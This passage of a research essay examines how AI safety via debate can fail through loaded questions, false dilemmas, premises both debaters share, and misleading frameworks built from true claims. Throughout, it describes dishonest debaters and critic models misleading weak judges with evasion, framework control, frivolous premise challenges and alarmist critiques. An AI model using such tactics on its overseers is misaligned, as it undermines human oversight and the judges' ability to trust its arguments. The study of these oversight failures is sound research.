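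Since people rarely list everything they agree on, Pilgram and Polcar pick out two cases that an analyst can recognise with confidence. The questioner presupposes either the conclusion under dispute or the opposite of something the respondent has already stated. A judge with a transcript could check for both, but neither check would catch "failing" in the hospital debate. Alice's conclusion is that the hospital should replace the software now, so the failure is only a premise for it, and Bob has never said that the software works.

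Moldovan (2022), in *Questions, Presuppositions and Fallacies*, argues that a loaded question presupposes something that is both new to the conversation and controversial. He says it doesn't matter whether the presupposition is false, since two people who wrongly believe that France has a king do nothing unfair by discussing his age. This definition is sensible as a rule of fair argument but too lenient for AI debate, where a false premise that both debaters accept in good faith can still produce a wrong verdict.

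Moldovan also distinguishes questions that seek an answer from rhetorical questions, which a speaker uses to persuade an audience. Alice's question about wrong rankings can serve both purposes, because she puts it to Bob and the judge reads it. Bob concedes nothing by refusing to answer, but the judge may still accept the premise.

### A debater's question and the question set for debate

When Alice asks the loaded question, Bob has a reason and a turn to contest it. He can block the premise as he would any other presupposition, at the risk of looking evasive. The risk grows when the premise is flattering to someone the audience admires. At a town meeting on race, a participant objected to "racial preferences". President Bill Clinton, who was moderating, asked him whether he favoured abolishing the Army's "affirmative-action program that produced Colin Powell", and demanded a yes or no. If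 the man had disputed that the programme produced Powell, he might have seemed to belittle a famous general.

Neither debater chose the debate's question. If experimenters have assigned Bob one of two answers, he can't reply that the hospital should repair the software. Walton's example of such a restriction is a multiple-choice exam without "none of the above", where a student can at best challenge the exam afterwards. Moldovan points out that people in ordinary conversation are plainly not limited to answering yes or no. A debate with two assigned answers does limit the debaters to those answers.

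Bob may still criticise the question in his speeches, and he will if that helps his assigned answer, as it does in the hospital debate. But if the question were "Which of its two suppliers should the hospital sue over the software's failures?", each debater would argue for suing one supplier. Neither would gain by saying that there were no failures to sue over, so the judge would have to raise that objection alone.

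### Objecting in court

Trial lawyers can object that a question assumes facts not in evidence. If the judge sustains the objection, the witness doesn't have to answer. The judge may also tell the jury to disregard the question, but the jurors have already heard it.

Cross-examination gives lawyers many chances to suggest facts. Caldwell and Elliot, in *Avoiding the Wrecking Ball of a Disastrous Cross Examination*, advise lawyers to phrase their questions as assertions that start with "Isn't it true" or end with "correct?", so that the lawyer tells the story and the witness merely agrees. They also warn that strong wording can backfire. In one domestic violence case, a defence lawyer asked the victim whether she had picked up an object with the aim of "smashing" the defendant in the face. She rejected that word and repeated that she was just going to hit him.

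In 1990, the psychologists Kassin, Williams and Saunders tested whether an objection undoes the harm of a presumptuous question. They had 105 mock jurors read about a rape trial in which the cross-examiner asked a question that implied something bad about the reputation of either the victim or an expert witness. Depending on the version, the witness denied it, the witness admitted it, or the witness's lawyer objected. The question significantly lowered the expert's credibility, even when the expert denied the implication or the judge sustained the objection. It did not affect the victim's credibility.

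The result for the expert is bad news for Bob, since a flat denial and a complaint about the question are his two easiest replies. But neither reply gave jurors any reason to think well of the expert. The victim's result means that loaded questions don't always work. Perhaps jurors rely on an expert's reputation because they can't check the testimony, but feel able to judge a victim's story for themselves. Or they may have resented an attack on a rape victim. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

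The study was also small. With two witnesses and three replies, there were at least six versions of the trial, so each had fewer than 18 readers on average. With groups that small, a study can easily miss a moderate effect, such as a small loss of credibility for the victim, and the effects it does detect tend to look larger than they are. A juror can also trust a witness less without changing their verdict.

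The expert's result also seems to conflict with Dodd and Bradshaw's finding that false presuppositions misled people much less when a partisan lawyer had written the questions, since a cross-examiner is openly partisan too. The most likely explanation is that Dodd and Bradshaw's students had seen the accident, while the mock jurors knew nothing about the expert beyond what they read. Dodd and Bradshaw themselves say that the interesting case is one where the presupposition might be true but the listener can't check it independently, and debate judges are often in that position.

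### Why a question can count as evidence

Listeners may believe a question's premise because they assume the questioner had grounds for it. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner tested this with recorded interviews in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (1982). The interviewer asked a woman either questions suited to an extrovert, such as what she would do to liven up a party, or questions suited to an introvert, such as when she had felt left out of a group.

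The 155 participants, all male students, heard the questions, the answers, both or neither. They then rated the woman from 1 (very introverted) to 7 (very extroverted). Those who heard neither gave an average rating of 4.40.

| What the students heard | Average rating after introvert questions | Average rating after extrovert questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 3.77 | 4.98 |
| Answers only | 3.49 | 5.47 |
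| Questions and answers | 3.66 | 5.25 |

The questions alone shifted the ratings, even though the students who heard only the questions readily described them as biased. Those who saw more bias also judged the woman more extremely, with a correlation of 0.41. Swann and colleagues suggest that these students took the slant as a sign that the interviewer already knew what the woman was like. If so, a judge can notice that a question is slanted and be misled by the slant itself.

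In a second experiment, with 198 students, the researchers told half of them that the interviewer had never met the woman and had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl. This removed the effect among students who heard only the questions. Their average ratings were 4.12 after introvert questions and 4.10 after extrovert ones, compared with 3.74 and 5.05 without the fishbowl story.

The story did not protect students who also heard the answers. Their ratings were 3.81 and 4.76, because the woman had gone along with the questions and the students treated her answers as evidence about her personality. This kind of cooperation is common. Swann and colleagues reanalysed 40 interviews from an earlier study and found that people had accepted the premises of leading questions 97% of the time, whether or not they had the trait in question.

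One result fits the explanation poorly. Of the 99 students who were not told where the questions came from, 59 said afterwards that the interviewer had known nothing about the woman. Either many of them made the assumption without realizing it, or something else contributed to the effect. The fishbowl result is still good evidence that a questioner's apparent grounds matter.

That would help explain why a sustained objection failed to restore the expert's credibility. Jurors learn from the ruling that the question was improper, but the lawyer could still know something damaging. Jurors might even be right to suspect this, since Caldwell and Elliot tell lawyers never to ask a question in cross-examination unless they already know the answer, for instance from an earlier statement or a document.

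Bob should therefore attack Alice's grounds as well as her wording. When she asks how many more patients the software must rank wrongly, he can point out that she has cited no incident report or error log. He should also avoid replying "five", because that answer would give the judge evidence that he accepts that the errors happened.

The fishbowl story suggests a remedy for loaded debate questions, too. If the person who wrote the hospital question knew nothing about the software's record, the organisers could tell the judge, who would then have less reason to treat the word "failing" as evidence about the software. The warning might do little, though, once both debaters had answered the question without challenging its premise, as the woman in the interviews did.

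### Telling jurors to disregard what they have heard

Psychologists have more evidence on the related question of whether jurors can ignore inadmissible evidence when a judge tells them to. In a University of Chicago project in the 1950s, mock juries awarded $37,000 in damages when they learned that the defendant had insurance, and $46,000 when the judge also told them to disregard it.

Instructions to ignore evidence don't usually backfire so badly, but they are unreliable. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not reliably remove the effect.

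Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, review two common explanations for why jurors may fail to disregard evidence when told to. One is that people resent being ordered not to think about something, so they give the forbidden evidence more weight. The other is that trying to suppress a thought can bring it to mind, especially when people are already working hard to follow a complicated case.

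Both explanations suggest that jurors need more than an order to disregard evidence, and two experiments from 1997 support this. In one, mock jurors convicted less often when they learned that a wiretap was unreliable than when they learned that investigators had obtained it illegally. In the other, a defence lawyer questioned the prosecutor's motives for introducing inadmissible testimony, and the conviction rate fell to about that of jurors who had never heard the testimony. Sandberg and colleagues note that a trial judge couldn't make the defence lawyer's argument, because judges must appear impartial. An opposing lawyer can make it, and so can Bob, but a consultant has no opponent to do so.

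Sandberg and colleagues then tried to build a stronger remedy. Their 322 mock jurors read about a fatal shooting in a bar, in which the defendant claimed self-defence. They also learned of an old conviction that the law did not allow them to consider. Everyone received the usual instruction to disregard it, and the researchers tested four additions:

- The judge explained that such an old conviction was less relevant than a recent one.
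- The defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised it because its case was weak.
- Jurors promised at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
- Jurors gave advice to help future jurors disregard such evidence.

None of the four had a reliable effect by itself. With all four together, the estimated chance of a "not guilty" vote rose from 48% to 60%. The researchers then tested the whole package on another 624 people:

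| What the mock jurors received | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No mention of the old conviction | 43.5% |
| The conviction, with no objection | 44.7% |
| The conviction and an instruction to disregard it | 46.5% |
| The conviction, the instruction and all four additions | 37.2% |

Sandberg and colleagues call the package promising, but their evidence for it is weak. The old conviction barely changed the verdicts, so there was almost no bias for any remedy to remove. The four groups did not differ significantly overall. The package did significantly better than the plain instruction only on a one-tailed test (a test for a difference in the predicted direction only), and even then barely, with a p-value of 0.049.

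Jurors who received the package also convicted less often than people who had never heard of the old conviction. That difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the package made jurors more lenient instead of just removing the old conviction's influence. A debate judge could overcorrect in the same way by deciding against Alice for asking an unfair question, even though her answer is right.

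### From mock jurors to debate judges

Lawyers often object that mock jurors are unlike real ones. Mock jurors work alone, with no real defendant and no other jurors to argue with, and those in the second Sandberg study spent about eight minutes on the task. The objection is weaker when the results are applied to AI debate. A debate judge may also work alone, read quickly and have little at stake in the answer, and the people in the 1990 experiment read their trial the way a debate judge reads a transcript.

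The bigger difference is that inadmissible evidence can be true and relevant, while a smuggled premise may have no evidence behind it. An illegal wiretap may record a genuine confession, and a juror who refuses to disregard it may reach a more accurate verdict. Jurors' reluctance to disregard useful information is therefore poor evidence that a judge would keep relying on a premise after learning that it was unsupported.

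Besides saying "no" like a witness or "objection" like a lawyer, Bob can cite the software's error rate and explain why two bad weeks after an update don't make it a failing system. The wiretap result suggests that this should work better than a bare objection, because jurors responded to a reason for doubting the evidence. Sandberg and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a reason by itself, but the reason they tested, that the conviction was old, was weak.

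In court, however, a neutral authority tells jurors that a question was improper. No one does this for a debate judge, who has to decide whether Bob is right or just making trouble, and may know too little about triage software to tell. On the other hand, a judge who works out that the premise is unsupported has not been ordered to disregard it, and so has no order to resent.

Researchers could test this directly by giving judges the same debate in four versions. In one, Alice asks a neutral question. In the other three she asks a loaded question, and Bob either ignores it, objects without explaining why, or explains what is wrong with it. The researchers would need to record what judges believed about the premise as well as whom they declared the winner. They would also need far more people than the 1990 experiment had. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that they needed about 145 people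 in each of four groups to detect a fairly modest difference between the groups.

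## False dilemmas and premises that both debaters share

The hospital question offers two options, replacing the triage software now or waiting. Alice can build an argument on that list. The hospital must replace the software or wait, it can't afford to wait, and so it must replace the software. Her argument has this form:

- A or B.
- Not B.
- Therefore, A.

Alice's argument is a disjunctive syllogism. It is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Bob could check every step of the reasoning without finding a mistake, because the mistake is in the first premise, which leaves out the option of repairing the hospital's software. The argument is a false dilemma because it treats an incomplete list of options as complete.

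### A valid argument with a missing option

Govier (2007), in *Two is a Small Number*, suggests that the clear structure of either-or arguments distracts people from a weak opening premise. Tomić (2021), in *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism*, gives a medical example: either a physician should prescribe pills or the symptoms will remain; the symptoms will not remain; so the physician should prescribe pills. The best reply is to name options the first premise leaves out, such as exercise or help with stress.

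If C stands for a missing option, the first premise should have been "A or B or C". Ruling out B then leaves "A or C", so Alice also has to argue against C. Bob only has to show that the hospital could repair the software, not that repairing it is the best plan.

Tomić reserves the name "false dilemma" for a different form of argument, which she had analysed earlier in the journal *Argumentation*. Suppose your boss treats a colleague unfairly. If you talk to him about it, he will resent it and carry on. If you avoid the subject, he will carry on because nobody has challenged him. So he will carry on whatever you do. This argument is also valid, and it also fails because it omits an option, since you could ask the human resources department to speak to him. Even when the list of options is complete, an argument of this form may mislead by leaving out some of an option's consequences. Many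 textbooks call both forms false dilemmas, and the distinction matters little here because an incomplete list makes either one unsound.

Philosophers have also argued about whether a false dilemma is a formal fallacy, meaning one whose fault lies in its logical form. Conces and Walters offer a method for showing that it is, but Tomić (2025), in *Is False Dilemma Really a Formal Fallacy?*, replies that the method fails and might make any argument count as a formal fallacy. If Tomić is right, a judge can't catch Alice by checking her logic and has to know something about hospital software.

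### When two options are enough

Two claims are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, as with "The hospital will replace the software this year" and "The hospital will not replace the software this year." A debate between contradictories covers every possibility. Two claims are contraries if they can't both be true but can both be false. "The hospital should replace the software" and "The hospital should leave the software alone" are contraries, because both are false if the hospital should repair it. A false dilemma usually treats contraries as contradictories.

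Govier describes other ways a two-way choice can go wrong, and several could affect a debate. Both options may be right, as when a hospital has good grounds to sue two suppliers. The terms may be too unclear to sort the cases, as "failing" and "working" may be. Or there may be no answer yet, as with a legal issue that no court has decided.

A speaker can fairly offer only two contrary options if something has ruled out the others. Tomić imagines a patient whose symptoms indicate either COVID-19 or seasonal flu. A laboratory test rules out COVID-19, so the doctor concludes that the patient has flu. This is good reasoning if the doctor has already excluded other infections, but a false dilemma if the doctor forgot to consider them.

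Circumstances can rule options out too. Lewiński (2013), in *Polylogical fallacies*, discusses Egypt's 2012 presidential election. Morsi, of the Muslim Brotherhood, and Shafiq, an official of the fallen regime, argued as if rejecting one of them meant accepting the other. But a third prominent candidate, Sabahy, opposed both the old regime and Islamist rule. The choice between Morsi and Shafiq was a false dilemma while Sabahy was running, but it accurately described the ballot once the two had reached the runoff.

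Macagno and Walton (2010) warn that it is hard to tell in a particular case whether such an opposition is used reasonably or fallaciously, because it is often unclear how to interpret what the speaker said. A judge can at least ask why the other options were left out. If Alice says that the hospital tried two repairs last year and both failed, she has given a reason for excluding repair, and Bob can dispute it.

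### How often people notice

Few experiments have measured how often people notice a false dichotomy. The most direct evidence comes from psychologists in Montreal, who gave students rules such as "being in Montreal is incompatible with being in Paris". The students then learned that someone was not in Montreal, and could answer that the person was in Paris, wasn't in Paris, or that they couldn't tell. "Can't tell" is correct, since the person might be in Rome.

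The researchers expected people to avoid the mistake when other possibilities came easily to mind. In a preliminary test, other students had listed as many alternatives as they could. They came up with about 45 in total for four broad categories, 12 for four narrower ones and 3 for four that were close to binary. The main experiment analysed answers from 230 students, each of whom saw only one kind of category:

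| Kind of category | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Someone who isn't in Montreal may not be in Paris. | 80% |
| Narrower | A polar animal that isn't a polar bear may not be a penguin. | 67% |
| Close to binary | Someone who doesn't vote for a bill may not vote against it. | 36% |

An earlier experiment with 95 students, which used causes and effects instead of categories, found a similar but smaller difference, 70% against 51%.

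Some of the errors in the last row may reflect common sense, because people who take part in a vote usually do vote one way or the other. The overall pattern is still worrying for debate, because AI debate is meant for judges who know less than the debaters, and a judge who knows little about triage software will have trouble thinking of a third option. The researchers told students only that two options excluded each other, so students who went wrong supplied the false premise themselves. In a debate, Alice would tell the judge outright that the hospital must do one or the other, which probably makes the missing option harder to notice.

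Training helps people spot false dichotomies. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos about false dichotomies and four other manipulation techniques. In the false-dichotomy experiment, 1,095 Americans watched either a 90-second video explaining the technique or a video about freezer burn. They then rated whether each of ten invented social media posts contained a false dichotomy, which about half did.

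People who had seen the training video were better at telling the two kinds of post apart, by 0.68 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the trained group would outscore a random person from the other group about 68% of the time. The video helped people less in distinguishing trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones, by 0.32 standard deviations. Some people apparently learned to spot the false dichotomy without trusting the post much less, and a judge who did that could still vote for Alice.

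The effect was also smaller outside the laboratory. The researchers ran the video as an advertisement on YouTube and, within a day, asked some viewers which technique, if any, a headline used. Viewers did better than other users, but the reported effect size corresponds to a gain of at most about 6.5 percentage points. The gain was clearest for a headline that made readers choose between improving schools and dealing with street crime. It could have been due to chance for a headline claiming that caffeine either keeps you awake for four hours or does nothing. Every headline in this test used a manipulation technique, so the results can't show whether the video also made people suspicious of fair choices.

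In both tests, Roozenbeek and colleagues asked people directly about manipulation techniques. A debate judge gets no such prompt and may be thinking about the subject of the debate, such as contracts and delivery dates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment on four biases in human judges, including the tendency to overlook fallacies. How often judges notice a false dilemma unprompted is still largely unknown.

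### Why neither debater corrects a shared mistake

If judges often can't think of the missing option, the opponent has to supply it. Lewiński doubts that a two-sided argument will reliably do this. He argues that when two people debate only two of several contrary positions, their dispute is itself a false dilemma. He imagines three people choosing a flight from Lisbon to Windsor. The first proposes an American Airlines flight that takes 16 hours. The second finds a British Airways flight that takes 14 hours for the same price, which would win if the discussion ended there. The third then mentions an Air Canada flight that takes 12 hours.

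A judge who heard only the first two people would at least have picked the better of their flights. The result is worse when both answers rest on the same false premise, because then neither is right. In the earlier hospital example, the question is which of its two suppliers the hospital should sue over the software's failures. Alice argues for suing the company that installed the software, and Bob argues for suing the company that wrote it, but the software never failed. Suppose also that the judge is perfect, accepting every correct objection and adjusting every belief by the right amount.

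Alice's answer is right only if the software failed and the installer is to blame. Let F stand for the claim that it failed. The probabilities of the two answers are then:

- **Alice:** P(F) × P(the installer is to blame, given F)
- **Bob:** P(F) × P(the writer is to blame, given F)

Suppose the judge starts out 90% sure that the software failed. If it did, the judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the installer is to blame and a 30% chance that the writer is. Bob then produces the error logs, and the judge's confidence that the software failed drops to 1%.

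| | Sue the installer (Alice) | Sue the writer (Bob) | Sue neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Bob shows the logs | 63% | 27% | 10% |
| After Bob shows the logs | 0.7% | 0.3% | 99% |

Bob still loses after convincing the judge that neither answer is right, because the judge has to choose between the two and Alice's answer is still more than twice as likely as his. P(F) appears in both products, so lowering it never changes which answer is ahead. Bob would have done better using that turn to blame the company that wrote the software. Alice has no reason to mention the logs either, because she is already winning. So the second of the four conditions, that the opponent must gain by raising the flaw, fails even with a perfect judge.

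There are two exceptions. If Bob proved beyond all doubt that nothing had failed, both answers would have a probability of zero and the judge would have to break a tie. A coin toss would then help whichever debater had been behind. The judge could also ignore the probabilities and reward whoever said the most useful true thing, as Irving and colleagues suggest. That would give Bob a good reason to show the logs. But a verdict for Bob is also a verdict for his answer, so anyone who reads only the result will conclude that the hospital should sue the company that wrote the software.

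The original hospital question works in a similar way because it allows only two answers, "replace" and "wait." Mentioning repair makes both look worse, so it helps Bob only if it hurts Alice's answer more than his own.

### A third verdict

The obvious remedy is to let the judge return a third verdict, "the question rests on a mistake". Its effect depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as a half, so the two debaters' scores always add up to 1. Suppose also that Alice has a 60% chance of winning if nobody questions the failures, and that the judge upholds every correct challenge.

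| Average scores | Nobody exposes the mistake | Bob exposes it | Alice exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two verdicts only | Alice 0.6, Bob 0.4 | No gain for Bob | No gain for Alice |
| Third verdict counts as a draw | Alice 0.6, Bob 0.4 | Alice 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Alice 0.5, Bob 0.5 |
| Third verdict is a win for whoever exposes the mistake | Alice 0.6, Bob 0.4 | Alice 0, Bob 1 | Alice 1, Bob 0 |

Under the draw rule, exposing the mistake helps Bob and hurts Alice, so the judge hears about it only if Bob, the weaker side, notices it. If exposing the mistake wins the debate, both debaters want to expose it first, which is the incentive debate needs.

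Letting debaters challenge premises also gives a dishonest debater a new way to win. Suppose the software did fail and Bob is defending the wrong supplier. He can claim that the failures never happened, that the contracts were never valid, that "failure" has no clear meaning, and so on for every premise of the question. If failed challenges carry no penalty, he has every reason to try them all. A judge who wrongly upholds only one challenge in twenty will uphold at least one of ten independent challenges about 40% of the time.

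The organisers could make a debater lose the whole debate if a challenge fails. Let *q* be the chance that the judge upholds Bob's challenge, and *w* his chance of winning if he doesn't make it. Bob gains by challenging whenever *q* is greater than *w*. This stops most frivolous challenges, but not those of a debater who is losing badly. If Bob has only a 10% chance of winning otherwise, he gains by attacking a sound premise whenever he has a better than 10% chance of fooling the judge. The penalty can also deter an honest debater from challenging. A debater with a 70% chance of winning otherwise does better to ignore a real mistake if the judge would recognise it only 60% of the time.

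A smaller penalty would deter fewer honest debaters but tempt more dishonest ones. Only a more accurate judge would reduce both problems. A third verdict therefore repairs the second condition by relying more on the third condition, that the judge accepts a correct objection.

Pragma-dialectics faults questioners who treat a disputed claim as agreed, and it also forbids the reverse. According to *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023), people may not falsely deny that something is an accepted starting point. This rule would stop Bob from arguing about contracts for three turns and then, when he is losing, denying that anything failed. But it could also stop an honest debater from rejecting a shared premise after discovering halfway through that it is false. Fairness to Alice may be a good reason to hold Bob to what he accepted, but the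 premise may still be false.

A better restriction might make the challenger name one premise, give evidence against it and explain why no listed answer would be right if that premise is false. A challenge based on the error logs would pass. Bob's complaint about the meaning of "failure" probably would not, since the hospital could have grounds to sue over a crash whatever anyone calls it.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

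A third verdict is less necessary if debaters can give any answer they like. In the original game, each debater states its own answer, so Bob could open with "The hospital should sue neither, because nothing failed". With a good judge, he would beat anyone who named a supplier, and Alice's best reply would be to give the same answer. But Bob has to think of this answer at the start. In the holiday example, a debater who switches to Hawaii partway through loses, and Bob would likewise lose if he named a supplier, then found the logs and changed his answer.

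Most later experiments gave up this freedom. For *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues reduced multiple-choice questions to the correct answer and one random wrong answer. In the main version, they assigned one answer to each debater. They also introduced open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it chooses and its opponent argues for the other. The judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice in open debate than in open consultancy, where nobody argues back, but did slightly worse when the choice was correct.

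That is good evidence for having an opponent, but it doesn't test shared false premises. Both versions offered two answers, and one was always right. One of the two choices was also always correct in *Confirmation bias* (2025), an oversight experiment, and participants were told that only one could be. The instructions warned them that a flaw in the argument for one choice does not prove the other, but gave them no reason to consider that both might be wrong.

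Letting debaters choose sides doesn't add a missing option. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) asked models which position they preferred to defend. A model that thought both positions rested on a mistake would still have had to pick one.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, went further by letting two AI advisers change their minds. The advisers look for the crux of their disagreement, and after each exchange they can keep their own answer or adopt the other's. Judges reached the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. But one of the two answers was always correct in the disagreements studied, and the formal rules give the advisers no way to introduce a third. The crux comes from a mismatch between the two arguments, so the advisers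 will not identify a premise they both accept as the crux. A shared false premise therefore leads to what Jiang and colleagues call the "agreement trap", in which both advisers settle on a wrong answer.

The most promising design gives the judge only one answer to assess. Elasky and colleagues have a proposer model write its own solution, and a critic model decides whether to agree with it. The judge then rules on whether the solution is correct, and both models can win or both can lose. If the proposer wrote "Sue the installer", the critic could object that nothing had failed, without having to defend suing anyone else.

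Their results also bear on the worry that debaters would attack everything. In the three pairings of models where the critic helped, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. But the researchers had not trained these critics to win debates, and such training could teach a critic to object whenever that helps it win. The coding and logic problems were also unlikely to involve contested premises.

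Li and colleagues likewise describe debate as an argument about whether an AI's output is correct. An answer is either correct or not correct, so this format avoids a false dilemma if the judge counts an answer with a false premise as not correct. People may not do that unprompted. A judge might find "The hospital should sue the installer" odd rather than false when there is nothing to sue over, as with "The king of France is bald." The judge's instructions should therefore say that such an answer loses.

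## Misleading frameworks built from true statements

If Alice blames the installer for failures that never happened, Bob can show that her premise is false. But a debater can also mislead a judge using only true statements, by choosing how to break the problem down. Researchers at OpenAI saw this happen in 2019, when they had people act out AI debates to test whether the honest debater would win.

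### Physics puzzles and lay judges

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes the experiments, which took place in the second half of 2019. People who understood physics well played the debaters, and people who knew little physics played the judge. Beth Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that the team wanted this gap in knowledge. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other tried to win with a clearly worse one.

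The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a firm grasp of concepts but little calculation. One question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team aimed to have judges pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

The researchers first planned a more conventional experiment, in which debaters would exchange free-text messages of up to 350 characters and online workers would judge the transcripts. They would then compare the judges' accuracy with that of people who had seen no debate or only a single explanation. But the debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them,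 and steered the conversation away from weak points in their arguments.

The team therefore dropped the statistical comparison and concentrated on finding tricks and changing the rules to stop them. This was a quick way to improve the rules, but it meant the researchers reported no success rate to compare with their 90% target. Their findings about tricks are the impressions of people who played and watched many debates, and nobody counted how often each trick worked.

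### Control of the framework

Barnes and colleagues had the impression that one debater could gain control of the framework for approaching the question. A dishonest debater would often break the problem down in the wrong way, then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater made this case well and the honest one could only attack it than when the honest debater built the case and the dishonest one attacked.

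An invented version of the ice question shows how this can happen. Suppose the cube consists of 110 grams of ice, which takes up 120 cubic centimetres, around a bubble of 30 cubic centimetres. Alice argues that the water level will fall:

1. When the ice melts, 30 cubic centimetres of air escape.
2. The ice shrinks from 120 to 110 cubic centimetres as it turns into water.
3. What is left of the cube therefore takes up 40 cubic centimetres less than the cube did.
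4. So the water level falls.

The first three claims are true, but the conclusion is false. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so (ignoring the tiny weight of the air) 110 cubic centimetres of the cube were below the surface and 40 were above it. The melted ice makes 110 cubic centimetres of water, which fills the space the cube took up below the surface, so the level stays the same.

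Alice smuggles in the premise that any loss of volume from the cube lowers the water. She never states it, but she relies on it when she adds up volumes. If Bob can only attack her argument, he has to tell a judge who knows no physics that the escaping air and the shrinking ice make no difference, which sounds like denying plain facts. If he had opened with an argument about weight, Alice would have had to explain why the bubbles matter.

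The same mistake is easy to make about the hospital's triage software. Alice might list 30 real errors that new software would have avoided last year and leave out the errors it would have introduced.

### Why checking a single claim misses the flaw

In the prime-counting game, a wrong total always meant that at least one half was wrong, so Bob could attack that half. Alice's argument about the ice reaches a wrong conclusion from a list of true claims. If Bob disputes the claim that air escapes, the judge confirms it and Alice wins. He also loses if he disputes her second or third claim.

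Alice makes three claims, P₁, P₂ and P₃, to support her conclusion, C. Her argument also needs a fourth premise, that if P₁, P₂ and P₃ are all true, then C is true. Since the three claims are true and C is false, this fourth premise must be false. But Bob can't attack it if the rules let him choose only from the claims Alice listed.

### Making both debaters build a case

The researchers' first fix was to give both debaters the same opportunities. Under the rules they came to prefer, the debaters write their opening arguments at the same time, each making two to four claims within a 250-character limit. They then object to each other's arguments, again at the same time, and one disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round. The honest debater therefore always gets to present a framework instead of just responding to one.

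In the ice debate, Bob would open with the rule about weight. The judge would then see two arguments that both seem to consist of true claims but reach opposite conclusions, and would know that at least one framework was faulty. Simultaneous cases can therefore reveal a premise hidden in the overall approach.

A judge may still be unable to tell which of two approaches to a problem is right. Barnes gave Filan the example of a physics problem that one debater analyses in terms of energy and the other in terms of forces. A debater may know that the energy approach works better only because it has worked better on many past problems. The other debater can claim the opposite experience, and the judge can't go through all those problems to check. Barnes hoped that a separate method, imitative generalisation, might turn such experience into written lessons that people could check, but she said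 that nobody had a practical version.

Two separate cases also leave a shared premise unchallenged. The rules could make this worse, because they required judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and to accept any claim both debaters agreed on. That was reasonable in an experiment where the honest debater understood the puzzle. In the hospital debate, it would lead the judge to accept that the software had failed simply because neither debater had questioned it.

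Some later experimenters have gone back to having one side build a case and the other attack it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that they replaced a two-proposer format with one proposer and one critic, because debaters whom the judge scores only on their final answers have no incentive to engage with each other. Among the more capable models, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening speech did about as well as judges who also saw rebuttals.

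Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to solve mathematics problems and another to criticise the solutions. The critic had the advantage, apparently because it saw the solution first and could tailor its critique to it. They had to limit the length of the critic's visible critiques because accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit.

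The critic's success in the mathematics experiment is poor evidence that an honest attacker can expose a misleading framework. The critic did not have to be honest, and it often relied on capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. Its success therefore does not clearly contradict the OpenAI finding that an honest debater does worse when it can only attack.

### Debating the step from claims to conclusion

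The OpenAI rules let debaters object to an argument's overall structure as well as to particular claims. The researchers later developed this into what they called meta-debate. Each argument comes with an extra question about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in this round. A debater who thinks the other side's claims are true but misleading can make this question the subject of the next round.

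In the ice debate, meta-debate could work like this:

1. Alice makes her three true claims about volume.
2. Bob leaves them alone and chooses the meta-debate question. He argues that her claims don't support her answer, because the missing 40 cubic centimetres were above the surface.
3. Alice either concedes this, and her argument fails, or disputes it.
4. If she disputes it, the next round is about where the 40 cubic centimetres were. The judge subtracts the 110 below the surface from the total of 150 and finds that Bob is right.

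The judge still has to accept that a floating object displaces its own weight, which may take another round. But Bob has turned Alice's unstated premise into a claim that the debate can settle. Of all the repairs, this one deals most directly with misleading frameworks.

Meta-debate works best when the dispute about the framework is factual. If Bob objects that Alice has left out the errors new software would introduce, a trial at another hospital might settle the matter. But if Alice thinks the hospital should minimise errors and Bob thinks it should minimise deaths, no trial can determine whose measure is right. The meta-debate question is then almost the same as the one the judge originally needed help with.

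Debaters can also abuse the freedom to argue about framing. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, recommends borrowing rules from American school debating contests. In reply, Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who now studies AI debate, warned that in the most competitive formats, debaters often don't discuss the announced topic at all.

The OpenAI researchers proposed a partial answer to this, called recursion payments. A debater loses a small part of its score each time it chooses what to discuss next. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can give up points a few times, expose the flaw, win the debate and recover the lost points. A dishonest one keeps losing points without ever reaching a flaw. A small deduction should discourage fewer honest challenges than a rule under which a failed challenge loses the whole debate. But the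 method still depends on the judge recognising the flaw at the end.

### Better answers instead of true ones

The researchers had originally thought of debaters' claims as either true or false. Barnes told Filan that this caused trouble, and gave the example "the king of France is bald". Filan thought the sentence was clearly not true and seemed false. Barnes replied that such cases are not always as clear as one might hope.

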